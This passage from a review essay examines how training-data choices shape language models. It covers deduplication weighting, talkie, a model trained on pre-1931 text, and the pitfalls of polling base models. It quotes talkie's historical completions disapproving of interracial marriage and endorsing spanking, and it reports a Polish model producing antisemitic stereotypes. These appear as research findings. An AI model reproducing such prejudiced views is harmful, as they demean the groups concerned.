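| Keep one per snapshot, as in FineWeb | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 |
| Keep one overall | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

A developer could call any of these neutral. Keeping every copy reproduces the web as a visitor might find it, and 500 editors presumably thought the story worth printing, while a single copy represents what people wrote, regardless of who republished it. FineWeb's rule removes copies within a snapshot but not across snapshots, so text counts more if it stays online and is crawled again. Whether a page is crawled again depends partly on Common Crawl's ranking of domains, so a blog with few incoming links is less likely to be counted twice.

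Counting every copy also gives the most weight to whoever can copy text most easily. Some sites print an agency's feed automatically. A government can place the same article on many sites, and Waight and colleagues found that the Chinese Communist Party's scripted news appeared mostly outside known government and news sites. By contrast, a blog post with a million readers counts as one page. Keeping a single copy of each text limits this advantage, but it gives a page of keywords the same weight as a widely reprinted investigation.

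Li and colleagues' collection of state media articles shows how much the rule matters. When they kept only the latest version of each web address, the English part shrank from 79 million articles to 21 million, while the part in other languages shrank only from 39 million to 37 million. The English articles came from FineWeb, and the others from FineWeb-2, whose developers had already removed duplicates across all snapshots. On average, an English article was therefore in the training data almost four times, and an article in another language barely more than once. Li and colleagues checked 3,000 articles with repeated addresses. The text was identical in 59% of them, and the rest differed only slightly in headers, footers or layout.

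This does not show that FineWeb favours state media over the rest of the English web. When FineWeb's team kept one document per address, it lost 71.5% of all tokens, close to the 73% of state media articles that Li and colleagues lost. Removing duplicates this way would therefore probably change state media's share of the corpus little. It has a larger effect on the balance between pages the crawler saved many times and pages it saved once, whoever published them.

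### Repeating documents on purpose

Later developers have tried to separate finding duplicates from deciding how much they should count. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan et al., 2025) describes a crawled corpus as "naturally upsampled", meaning that it already repeats some texts more than others. A good article may have many copies because people repost it, while a cookie notice may have many because companies share a template. For TxT360, a corpus made from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and 14 other sources, the team kept one copy of each document and recorded how many duplicates it had found. Users can apply these counts to restore the web's frequencies or choose different ones.

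*K2-V2* (2025) describes how the same project used these counts in training a model with 70 billion parameters. A web document with 2 to 5 copies appears 3 times in the training data, one with up to 100 copies appears 5 times, one with up to 1,000 appears 8 times, and one with more than 1,000 appears 10 times. In the example, the agency story would appear 10 times and the blog post 3 times. The team chose these numbers by judgement and small experiments, and writes that removing duplicates first makes repetition "a design choice, not an accident". When choosing which copy to keep, the team preferred curated sources to Common Crawl and newer documents to older ones.

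Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, object that these weights favour the most copied documents, which they found to be of generally lower quality. The K2 team's findings support this objection, since its clusters of 1,000 or more documents were mostly disclaimers, terms and conditions and other templates. But such documents make up only about 0.01% of the English web text in K2-V2's training mix, because the team kept just one from each cluster before repeating it. The weights for moderately copied text matter far more, because documents with at least one duplicate supply about 65% of that web text.

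For FineWeb-2, Penedo and colleagues used their quality filters to decide how many times to repeat each document. They first removed duplicates across all snapshots within each language and recorded the size of each cluster of duplicates. Then they measured the filters' rejection rate at each cluster size. In French and most other languages they checked, the rate was highest for documents with no copies or very many, and lowest in between. Documents from the cluster size with the lowest rejection rate appear 10 times in the training data. Those from sizes with an above-average rate appear once, and the rest fall in between.

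Weighting texts this way generally raised benchmark scores, including in languages where deduplication alone had done little. It also makes the weights depend on earlier decisions about quality. The team set many of its filter thresholds using each language's Wikipedia, so a text's weight depends partly on whether other texts with the same number of copies are formatted like Wikipedia articles.

Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *xGen-small Technical Report*, criticise developers who remove only some duplicates and present the result as ordinary cleaning. They argue that this "bakes a crucial sampling decision into preprocessing", where other researchers cannot easily test it. They suspect that developers have an incentive to leave some copies in, because this can make a new corpus look better on benchmarks. For their own models, they recorded the number of copies of each text and used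 it as one of several signs of quality. They also recorded how many snapshots and domains each text appeared in. These counts would distinguish a news agency story that 500 sites printed for a week from a reference page that one site kept online for ten years.

Sometimes a computing convenience sets the number of copies. Developers often split a large corpus into parts, called shards, and remove duplicates only within each one. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that copies in different shards never meet, so the number that survive depends on how the developer split the data. If $m$ copies fall at random into $K$ shards, the expected number left is

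$$K\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^m\right]$$

About 10 of the agency story's 500 copies remain with 10 shards, and about 99 remain with 100 shards. The blog post has one copy either way, so the choice of how to divide the work between computers changes the ratio of story copies to blog post copies about tenfold.

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on multilingual corpora, counts each existing dataset that contains a document as a vote for that document's quality, on the grounds that several filtering methods have independently approved it. This works in any language, but the filters are less independent than the argument requires. FineWeb's team, for instance, borrowed rules from both C4 and Gopher, so a page that suits those rules can get several votes for the same feature.

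### The technical defence

Many engineers would say that deduplication is just maintenance. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) argues that repeated documents add no new knowledge, waste computing power and make a model more likely to memorise passages instead of learning general patterns. The K2 team says deduplication also helps keep benchmark questions out of the training data, where they would inflate scores. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeating a small part of the training data made a model worse at predicting new text. It also notes that developers increasingly have to repeat text anyway, because they have used up the high-quality public supply.

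These are good reasons to remove a cookie notice that appears a million times, since doing so excludes no one's views, but they are weaker reasons to keep exactly one copy of everything. FineWeb's team tried keeping one copy and gained almost nothing, and the K2 and FineWeb-2 teams deliberately put repetition back. None of these teams measured how its rule changed the model's opinions or whose phrasing the model picked up.

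Repeated documents can also add to what a model learns, because it learns from frequencies. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B further on documents that asserted 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100, and 0.32 with 500. Most of the gain came within the first 100 documents, which supports limiting very large clusters, but that gain was considerable. This was additional training on a narrow set of claims, so the figures may not carry over to pretraining.

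MinHash detects repeated wording, so it can miss a claim repeated in different words. If 500 newspapers print the same agency report, a developer who keeps a single copy counts it once, but if each newspaper rewrites the report, the software finds few matches and the claim counts hundreds of times. A publisher with enough staff, or a language model to do the rewriting, can therefore keep its extra weight in the training data.

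## Talkie: a model trained only on text from before 1931

FineWeb, C4 and GPT-3's filtered crawl differ in whose text they keep, but all three come from the recent web. One way to test how much a base model's behaviour depends on that source is to train the same model on an entirely different corpus. Talkie, a language model trained only on English text from before 1931, comes close to this experiment.

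In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter base model on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The text stops at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a twin on FineWeb, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

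The team made the pair because nearly every current model has learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models produced. They ask how much of what researchers know about language models is about human language and culture in general, and how much is about "this one dataset—the web". On GitHub, where the team uses the name talkie-lm, they warn that the two corpora differ in subject matter as well as date.

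### What changes with the corpus

On standard tests, the 1930 model did about as well as its twin at basic language understanding and arithmetic, but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that subject matter and scanning errors explain much of the rest. In their experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from old texts transcribed by ordinary scanning software as from human transcriptions of them. Simple cleaning of the software's transcriptions raised this to about 70%.

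Some tests also favour modern prose. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took questions about cooking, fishing and other timeless activities from HellaSwag, the test of everyday situations, and had Claude rewrite them in an older setting and style. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern base model, fell from 66% to 54%, while that of their own TypewriterLM, trained on text up to 1913, rose from 36% to 40%. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on how closely the test's wording resembles the training data.

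Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, compared the two talkie base models. They wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question names a context, such as a 1922 history of Indian education by a nationalist historian, and comes with at least one authentic answer and three to seven wrong ones. They took the model's choice to be the answer with the lowest average loss per token, meaning the one whose wording was most probable under the model.

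| Base model | Filling in missing text | Writing to fit a context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, text before 1931 | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie's twin, FineWeb | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |

Guessing would get very roughly 13–25% right. The twin did no better than that on the first two kinds of question, because the answers are long enough for style to affect their probability, and it often assigned a higher probability to a modern wording than to the original. The difference may be somewhat inflated, since both projects drew on books that Harvard digitised and some of the passages may have been in talkie's training data. Even so, this is good evidence that changing the corpus changes which sentences a model treats as typical.

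The 1930 model still represents its period imperfectly. Its scores are low in absolute terms, and its corpus includes some later text because of wrong dates or modern introductions to old books. Talkie therefore has information about later subjects such as the United Nations and the division of Germany.

### Moral judgements from old text

For *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) took twelve questions on moral topics from old opinion surveys and turned them into unfinished sentences. They drew 25 completions of each sentence from talkie and chose one to represent it, usually from the side that came up most often. Three of talkie's completions were:

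- Marriage between a man and a woman of different races is "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".
- Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse".
- The death penalty for murder is "justifiable", because murder is so dreadful that no punishment could be too severe.

The researchers gave the same sentences to GPT-5.5, a modern assistant from OpenAI. They report its answers as a total, with GPT-5.5 taking the opposite side to talkie on ten of the twelve topics. The twelve also included contraception, same-sex relations and women in high political office.

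That total exaggerates the contrast. The researchers chose contested topics, and in 94 of 300 trial completions GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so they made it choose between two verdicts. On spanking and euthanasia, some completions took one side and some took the other, so a single example makes the lean look more consistent than it was.

The two models also differed in more than their corpus. The control was GPT-5.5 rather than talkie's twin, and both GPT-5.5 and talkie had been post-trained. (One passage in the paper's appendix says that talkie had no instruction tuning, but another calls the version in the experiment instruction-tuned.) Levine and colleagues began talkie's post-training with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, because modern examples would have taught it modern behaviour. But they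 then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They accept that this made talkie's behaviour less true to the period, and a smaller version wrote in listicles after this training.

The old text is a much better explanation for talkie's answer on interracial marriage than the modern AI judges, which would presumably have pushed it towards modern attitudes. To measure how much of the gap comes from the corpus, researchers would have to give the same sentences to the two base models. Yakura and colleagues say the twin is the closer comparison.

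### Who gets into an archive

Talkie's completions show what was common in its corpus, which may differ from what was common among people in 1930. The corpus is hard to check because the team did not release it with the model. Willison's blog post *Introducing talkie*, which has the same title as the team's report, quotes Levine as saying that the team will try to share the data or the scripts to rebuild it. Two other historical projects describe their sources more fully.

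TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and a training corpus of 54 billion tokens. Digitised books from Harvard's library supply 97.7% of the tokens. British parliamentary debates make up 0.36%, and trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, 0.07%. Most of the books are American, and the smaller collections add British text, but English from other parts of the world is missing. Luo and colleagues write that the model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview".

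A piece of writing reaches such a model only if somebody published it, a library kept it and somebody scanned it. Suppose group $g$ wrote an amount of text $w_g$, and its text had chances $p_g$, $k_g$ and $s_g$ of getting through these three steps. The group's share of the corpus is then

$$\frac{w_g\,p_g\,k_g\,s_g}{\sum_h w_h\,p_h\,k_h\,s_h}$$

If two groups wrote the same amount, but one group's writing was twice as likely to get through each of the three steps, that group would end up with eight times as much text.

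Kocur (2026) documents these steps unusually well in *Wieszcz-XIX*, which describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. The digital library of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków supplied 78.6% of the text. Nearly all the scanned documents are periodical issues. Poland was then divided between three empires, and 62% of these documents came from Austria-Hungary, 23% from the Russian Empire and 6% from the German Empire.

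Poland's National Library has the best collection of newspapers and magazines from the period, but the corpus includes none of it. The library's server refused requests for the text when Kocur collected the corpus in the summer of 2026. By November anyone could download the text without logging in, so a corpus built a few months later could have had a different balance of newspapers.

These accidents also affect spelling. Polish printers of the time wrote words such as "komisja" (commission) with either *-cja* or *-cya*. The *-cja* form accounts for 52% of such words in the corpus's text from the Russian Empire, 24% in text from Austria-Hungary, 7% in text from the German Empire and 28% in the whole corpus. Kocur's largest model, with 349 million parameters, used it 27% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rate in text held back from training. If the corpus had contained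 equal numbers of these words from the Russian Empire and Austria-Hungary and none from elsewhere, the corpus rate would have been 38%. The model's spelling therefore depends on which cities' newspapers a library in Kraków kept and scanned.

The same training also led the models to reproduce prejudice. When prompted with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a newspaper phrase of the period, a smaller model in the series produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model imitated a demographic report and invented contradictory figures for the number of Jews.

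That prompt was likely to produce such text, so Kocur also tried 2,577 prompts from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. About 12% of the largest model's continuations mentioned one anyway. Kocur read 32 of these 320 continuations and judged three prejudiced. At that rate, about 1% of all the continuations would be prejudiced, although three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Kocur regards the prejudice as evidence that the model learned its target distribution "without sanitising it". The 2026 paper *Lüshi-1840* likewise reports that its model of Classical Chinese reproduces the sources' outlook on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

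### Whether the modern web is different

Talkie, TypewriterLM and Kocur's models learned to match their training text in the same way as a model trained on the web. Talkie isn't neutral on interracial marriage, even though it reflects a large body of text whose lean no one chose. Reflecting such text is therefore not enough to make a model neutral.

Few people would accept that talkie is neutral. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a report in the Hungarian magazine Múlt-kor on an analysis by the researchers Polay, Farr and Jack, calls talkie exclusionary, racist and sexist in its headline. Anyone who thinks that a model trained on the web is neutral but talkie is not needs to explain what the web has that the archive lacks.

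The web is arguably broader and more open than publishing was before 1931. Most writers then needed an editor and a printer to reach the public, whereas almost anyone with a phone can now post. Common Crawl collects pages from tens of millions of domains, while one university library supplies nearly all of TypewriterLM's corpus.

A model trained on the web can imitate the past because the web contains a good deal of old text, but talkie cannot imitate 2026. Models have quickly become better at imitating the past. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that GPT-4o's continuations of books from 1905–1914 mostly read like twenty-first-century prose, even after 20 examples. In *Chronologic*, a classifier usually dated GPT-6 Astra's imitations to within four years of the target, but the model still tended to caricature the period,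 for instance by making female characters too pious.

These are good reasons to prefer the web if the aim is to represent more people and more kinds of writing. But the difference is one of degree, because the web also overrepresents some languages and writers. The Polish National Library's server kept text out of Kocur's corpus, much as a newspaper's robots.txt file keeps text out of a modern one.

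Training talkie on a broader range of text would not have made it neutral either. A model trained on every conversation held in Britain and the United States in 1930 would almost certainly still express disapproval of interracial marriage, because most people at the time disapproved of it. Better sampling makes a model more representative of the people of its time, but not even-handed on questions where most of them agreed.

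Neutrality could be defined only relative to a model's own time, so that talkie is neutral for 1930 and a web model is neutral for today. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it gives up a fixed zero point because the baseline changes with the corpus. Talkie's neutrality for 1930 is also hard to establish. Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's side with the majority in the earliest available Gallup polls, and they matched on only five of eight questions. All of these polls are later than talkie's corpus, so the mismatch could reflect changing opinion, unrepresentative text or both.

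A person can also prefer today's text because it is more accurate or more just, without thinking it is neutral. Today's text is largely better on facts. Underwood and colleagues mention that writers in the early twentieth century often explained beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1, as a fungal infection. Many people would add that attitudes to race have improved as well.

People may find it harder to notice a lean in text from their own time. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people in the United States and Britain talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5. Talkie's users often questioned it about women's rights, race and homosexuality. GPT-5.5's users tended to describe it as familiar and broadly in line with their own values, although some complained of a liberal bias. OpenAI's post-training probably explains part of this reaction, and the researchers did not formally analyse the comments.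 But people tend to notice assumptions they disagree with, and a reader in 1930 might have found talkie's answer on marriage unremarkable.

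## Giving base models opinion polls: what the answers measure

Yakura and colleagues checked talkie's moral judgements against old Gallup polls. Other researchers have given polls to models trained on the modern web to learn whose views the models have absorbed. A base model that reflects the views of the people who wrote its corpus should give answers that resemble theirs, while an impartial one should not lean to either side. Both expectations assume that the answers depend on the content of the questions.

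### How to poll a text predictor

A base model only continues text, so researchers write the question as a text whose obvious next token is an answer:

```
Question: Should the government spend more, about the same or less on public transport?
A. More
B. About the same
C. Less
Answer:
```

They then read off the probability that the model gives to "A", "B" and "C" as the next token. Suppose these are 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. The other 80% goes to tokens that don't answer the question, such as a line break. The researchers ignore those tokens and rescale the rest, so "more" gets

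$$\frac{0.12}{0.12+0.05+0.03}=60\%$$

After rescaling, "more" gets 60%, "about the same" gets 25% and "less" gets 15%. The researchers treat these figures like the shares of people who chose each answer in a poll. The rescaled percentages always add up to 100, even when the model gives the listed answers hardly any probability.

### OpinionQA

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used this method to build OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 polls that Pew Research ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. Pew's data show the answers of 60 groups, defined by characteristics such as income, religion and party. The researchers polled nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date.

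To compare a model with a group, they numbered the options in order and used the Wasserstein distance, $W$. This is the smallest total movement that turns one set of answers into the other, so moving 30% of the answers by one step gives $W = 0.3$. With $N$ options, closeness on a question is

$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

A score of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means everyone in the group chose one end of the scale and the model chose the other. The researchers averaged the scores over all questions. The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, a post-trained model from the same series.

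| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The base models' answers were closest to those of people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. All nine models were further from the general population than even the least typical of the 60 groups was. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the base models resembled one another because they had all learned from snapshots of the internet and so imitated similar groups of writers.

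The post-trained model's scores are lower in every row partly because it typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, such as approval of Joe Biden, whereas people in any group disagree with each other. On contentious topics, its answers were close to those that liberals and moderates chose most often, but they left out the minority views in both groups.

### Census questions

A base model's answers to an opinion poll are hard to check because nobody knows how the people who wrote its training data would have answered. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) therefore uses 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. It compares the answers of 43 models with those of about 3.2 million people.

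Americans are split almost evenly between male and female, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. A model that mirrored the population would give balanced answers to the first question and lopsided answers to the second. Instead, each base model spread its answers about equally widely on both, and the spread depended much more on the model's size than on the question.

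To find out why, the researchers shuffled the options while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. Every model favoured whichever option was labelled "A", and the smallest models did so most strongly. The researchers also shuffled letters and positions separately for some of the base models, and the letter generally affected the choice more than the position did. When they replaced the letter "B" with "I", small models switched to preferring "I".

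The researchers attribute this to how often "A" and "I" begin English sentences. We would expect this from a training objective that rewards predicting common tokens. When they used letters with similar frequencies, such as "R", "S" and "N", the letter mattered somewhat less but the position mattered more.

They then averaged each model's answers over the different orders. The base models' averages were close to an even split on almost every question, regardless of model size. Other wordings of the prompt gave similar results.

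The public transport question shows how averaging produces this result. Suppose a model always gives 60% to "A", 25% to "B" and 15% to "C", whatever the options are. With the options as printed, its most likely answer is more spending. If we reverse them, its most likely answer is less spending. Over all six orders, each option gets each letter twice, so its average is (60 + 25 + 15) / 3, or 33.3%. The table compares this model with three imaginary groups, using the OpinionQA measure.

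| Group's answers (more / same / less) | Options as printed | Options reversed | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided: 35 / 35 / 30 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.975 |
| Mostly "more": 80 / 15 / 5 | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| Mostly "less": 5 / 15 / 80 | 0.400 | 0.850 | 0.625 |

Depending on the order, the model seems to represent people who want more spending or people who want less. Averaging the results from both orders makes it seem to represent the divided group very well, although its answers have nothing to do with public transport.

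Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern throughout their data. Models seemed to represent whichever groups spread their answers most evenly across the options, and the ranking of groups was similar for nearly all models. The same was true of the Pew polls. In OpinionQA, people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics give the most even answers among the income, ideology and religious groups. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found poorly represented, give the least even answers in their categories. Base models' apparent resemblance to certain Americans is therefore weak evidence about who wrote the training data.

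Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the options and found that their main results held. But shuffling can't rule out this explanation, because near-even answers stay near-even in any order. The explanation fits the base models better than text-davinci-003, which usually put almost all its probability on one option. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not rerun the Pew polls on OpenAI's models because of the cost, so it is less clear whether the shift towards liberals was also an artefact.

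Post-trained models' answers to the census questions varied more from question to question, but they were not consistently closer to the population's. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Base models may have learned something about the population despite these results. A model may predict a news article about birth rates well but fail to use that knowledge when choosing from a lettered list. A near-even answer in this format is poor evidence that the model is impartial or that its corpus is balanced.

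### Why incoherent answers look centrist

Researchers often summarise answers to a set of statements with a stance score, which is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by their sum. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of a model's answers track the content of the statements, and that these answers on their own would give a score of $s$. The rest are coin flips, which contribute zero on average. The expected score is

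$$E[S]=q\,s+(1-q)\cdot 0=q\,s$$

If a model has a true score of 0.6 and $q = 0.2$, then 20 out of 100 answers track the content, with 16 agreements and 4 disagreements. The other 80 split evenly on average, 40 to 40. The total is 56 agreements and 44 disagreements, a score of 0.12, so a model with a strong lean looks almost centrist.

Another model might understand every statement and agree with 56 out of 100. It would get the same score, and collecting more answers from both models would not separate them. Asking about each statement twice, in different words, would. If each answer tracks the content with probability $q$, independently of the other, the chance that the two answers match is

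$$q^2+\frac{1-q^2}{2}=\frac{1+q^2}{2}$$

That is 52% for the model with $q = 0.2$, and 100% for the model that understands every statement.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight post-trained models the Political Compass, a test of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, was a clear case of false centrism, scoring near the centre because its strong answers cancelled out. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" nearly 80% of the time, but its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction exactly as often as chance would predict. The largest Gemma model's answers pointed in that direction about 70% of the time.

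Answers that ignore the content can still follow a pattern. If their expected score is $b$, the expected total becomes $qs + (1-q)b$, and a fixed pattern can look like a strong opinion. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picked the first option on the Political Compass, with the options in their usual order, would score 4.36 towards the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to 10.

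Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case of such a habit in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*. They showed models one politician's answers to 60 questions from a Swiss voting advice questionnaire and had the models predict that politician's answer to a further statement. They did this for seven statements and 192 members of parliament. The base model of OLMo 7B, an early model in the series that led to Olmo 3, predicted "no" all 1,222 times.

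Those 1,222 predictions cover only seven statements, and OLMo no longer always predicted "no" when the prompt was shorter. But if the predictions were opinions, they would mean that OLMo rejected all seven statements, on subjects from free markets to redistribution.

The same study shows that a model can get a low bias score despite poor understanding. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap between the model's average prediction and the politicians' average answer was 9.2 percentage points before post-training and 9.4 after, so the two versions were about equally biased by that measure. But the base model predicted only 54.5% of individual answers correctly, compared with 83.9% for the post-trained version. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61.6% of the time. The base model's bias was small mainly because its predictions stayed near the middle.

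This can mislead any comparison that uses the base model as a baseline. If post-training raised $q$ from 0.2 to 0.9 and left the underlying lean of 0.6 unchanged, the score would rise from 0.12 to 0.54. A researcher could easily conclude that post-training had created the lean, when it had only made the model answer the questions more often.

Bladon and Bent's results for Qwen 2.5 are open to this objection. The post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1, or 95% of the time. If the base model had the same lean, but only a fifth of its answers tracked the accounts of the conflicts and the rest split evenly, it would favour China about 59% of the time, at odds of 1.4 to 1. There is no evidence that this happened, and the base model showed even less preference than that. But calling such a model neutral also requires evidence that its answers tracked the accounts.

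### Better ways to ask

One improvement is to test whether a model's answers are consistent across rewordings. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) uses 239 statements from European voting advice websites. Each statement comes in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a statement with the opposite meaning. Combining these with 12 instructions gives 72 prompts per statement, and sampling 30 answers to each prompt gives 2,160 answers.

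The negations correct for a model's tendency to agree. If a model agrees both that childcare should be free and that it should not be, the two answers cancel out instead of counting as support for free childcare. But contradictory answers like these produce a score near zero, so researchers still have to report consistency separately. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) evaluated how robust models' answers to the same statements were, then compared the models' political opinions across languages.

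Examples of answered questions also help. Haller and colleagues found that without examples, "yes" and "no" were usually not among a base model's ten most likely next tokens. When 60 answered questions came first, the models gave usable answers that changed little across 50 paraphrases. But the Llama base models were nearly as stable when the example answers were random as when they came from a real politician, so the examples apparently taught those models the format more than the politician's views. The most stable model, OLMo's base, always answered "no", so stability is necessary but not sufficient to show that answers reflect political views.

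Researchers can also let the model write freely. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) varied which term the question named for the same judgement. The label that models chose differed in 27% of cases, but the judgement they expressed in a free sentence differed in only 8%. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which the first-token probabilities of post-trained models often did not match the answers they then wrote.

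Free text suits base models because they can complete a sentence, as talkie did on marriage and punishment, without having learned to answer questions. However, someone then has to judge which side each completion supports, and some support neither.

A more radical solution is to skip the questions and measure the probability that models assign to existing political text. Lerner and Yvon (2026) did this with party manifestos and parliamentary speeches in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, partly because earlier researchers had found polls unusable on base models, whose answers varied too much with the wording. Assigning probabilities to text is what a base model learned to do, and the method works the same way after post-training. Scores before and after post-training correlated at 0.99, which is relevant to where political lean comes from.

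This method is weak because a text's probability depends on its subject and style as well as its politics. The researchers matched the parties' texts for length but could not control what the parties discussed. In Portuguese parliamentary speeches, texts from the far-right party Chega were harder for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B to predict than the Socialists' texts, averaging 592 bits per text against 521. But texts from Livre, a left-wing green party, were harder still at 598, so a simple preference for the left can't explain the order.

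Comparing nearly identical sentences removes most differences in style. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) proposes measuring how improbable each version is under the model, for example "he" or "she" after a sentence about a doctor. A researcher could likewise compare "The government should spend more on buses" with the same sentence using "less". The model might assign "more" a higher probability just because "spend more" is a common phrase, so the test would need many pairs, including some where "more" is the conservative answer.

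Even a model that matched a population's answers on every question might not represent the people in it, because people's opinions are correlated. Those who support one policy often oppose another, for example. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model reproduces these correlations, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They steered the model towards particular groups, either by telling it to answer as a member or by training it further on the group's Reddit posts. The extra training brought answers to individual questions closer to the survey, but neither method reproduced the correlations between answers.

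### Whether newer models are steadier

People's answers also depend on wording, and a defender of polling models might argue that pollsters get useful results anyway. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models react to wording as people do, using 2,578 pairs of questions and nine models. Some pairs differed in ways known to sway people, such as a leading question or a reversed list of options. Others differed only in typing errors that people read past.

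No model's answers shifted as people's do across all the types of rewording, and typing errors changed every model's answers. The Llama 2 base models were more likely than the post-trained versions to change their answers in response to leading wording, but typing errors affected them less. Pollsters can correct for people's habits because those habits are fairly regular, but the same corrections would not work for these models. The right correction may also differ before and after post-training.

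Recent post-trained models seem to have become less sensitive to the order of answer options. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, reversed the options and found that scores hardly changed on average. Models' average scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93 for multiple-choice answers and 0.73 for open ones.

Models' answers still depend on how the question is asked. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), rewording the prompt and reversing a five-point scale changed models' ratings of tweets by an average of 1.05 points, enough to turn "neutral" into "support". *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tried four other ways of prompting nine models on 24 issues, and the stance stayed the same in 118 of 216 cases. Some of the changes may be reasonable, because one method gave the model an opposing argument.

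Larger models often give more consistent answers, but not always. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that smaller models sometimes reversed their vote on a motion after it was paraphrased, while larger ones rarely did. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes earlier studies with similar results, though even the larger models in those studies remained sensitive to wording. But *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared sizes within the Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen families and found that consistency improved with size only in DeepSeek.

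Most of this newer evidence comes from post-trained models, so it is weak evidence about whether base models have become easier to poll. They may well have become easier, since developers such as the Olmo 3 team now include instruction data at the end of base training. That would probably make a base model better at answering questions with lettered answers, but its answers would also partly reflect the people and models that wrote the instructions.

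## Political lean in the training data and in the model: OLMo 2 and other comparisons

Polls can make a base model look centrist when its answers are merely incoherent, so poll results alone reveal little about what it learned from its corpus. If the developer has published the corpus, researchers can also measure the text's political lean and compare it with the model's. The Allen Institute for AI published the pretraining and post-training data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Ceron and colleagues made this comparison for OLMo 2 in 2025 and repeated it for Olmo 3 in a 2026 revision of their paper.

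### Left and right in the corpus

The researchers took uniform random samples of about 300,000 documents from Dolma, OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus, and 200,000 from Dolmino, a more selective corpus used at the end of pretraining. They left out code and mathematics. A language model then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The "neutral" label covers sports reports and medical studies as well as balanced political writing.

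| Training data | OLMo 2: left / right | Ratio | Olmo 3: left / right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 4.2% / 1.5% | 2.8 | 3.8% / 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Late pretraining | 5.2% / 1.6% | 3.1 | 3.1% / 1.8% | 1.7 |
| Post-training: worked examples | 1.5% / 0.1% | 12 | 2.3% / 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Post-training: preferences | 1.8% / 0.3% | 6.3 | 1.9% / 0.4% | 4.5 |

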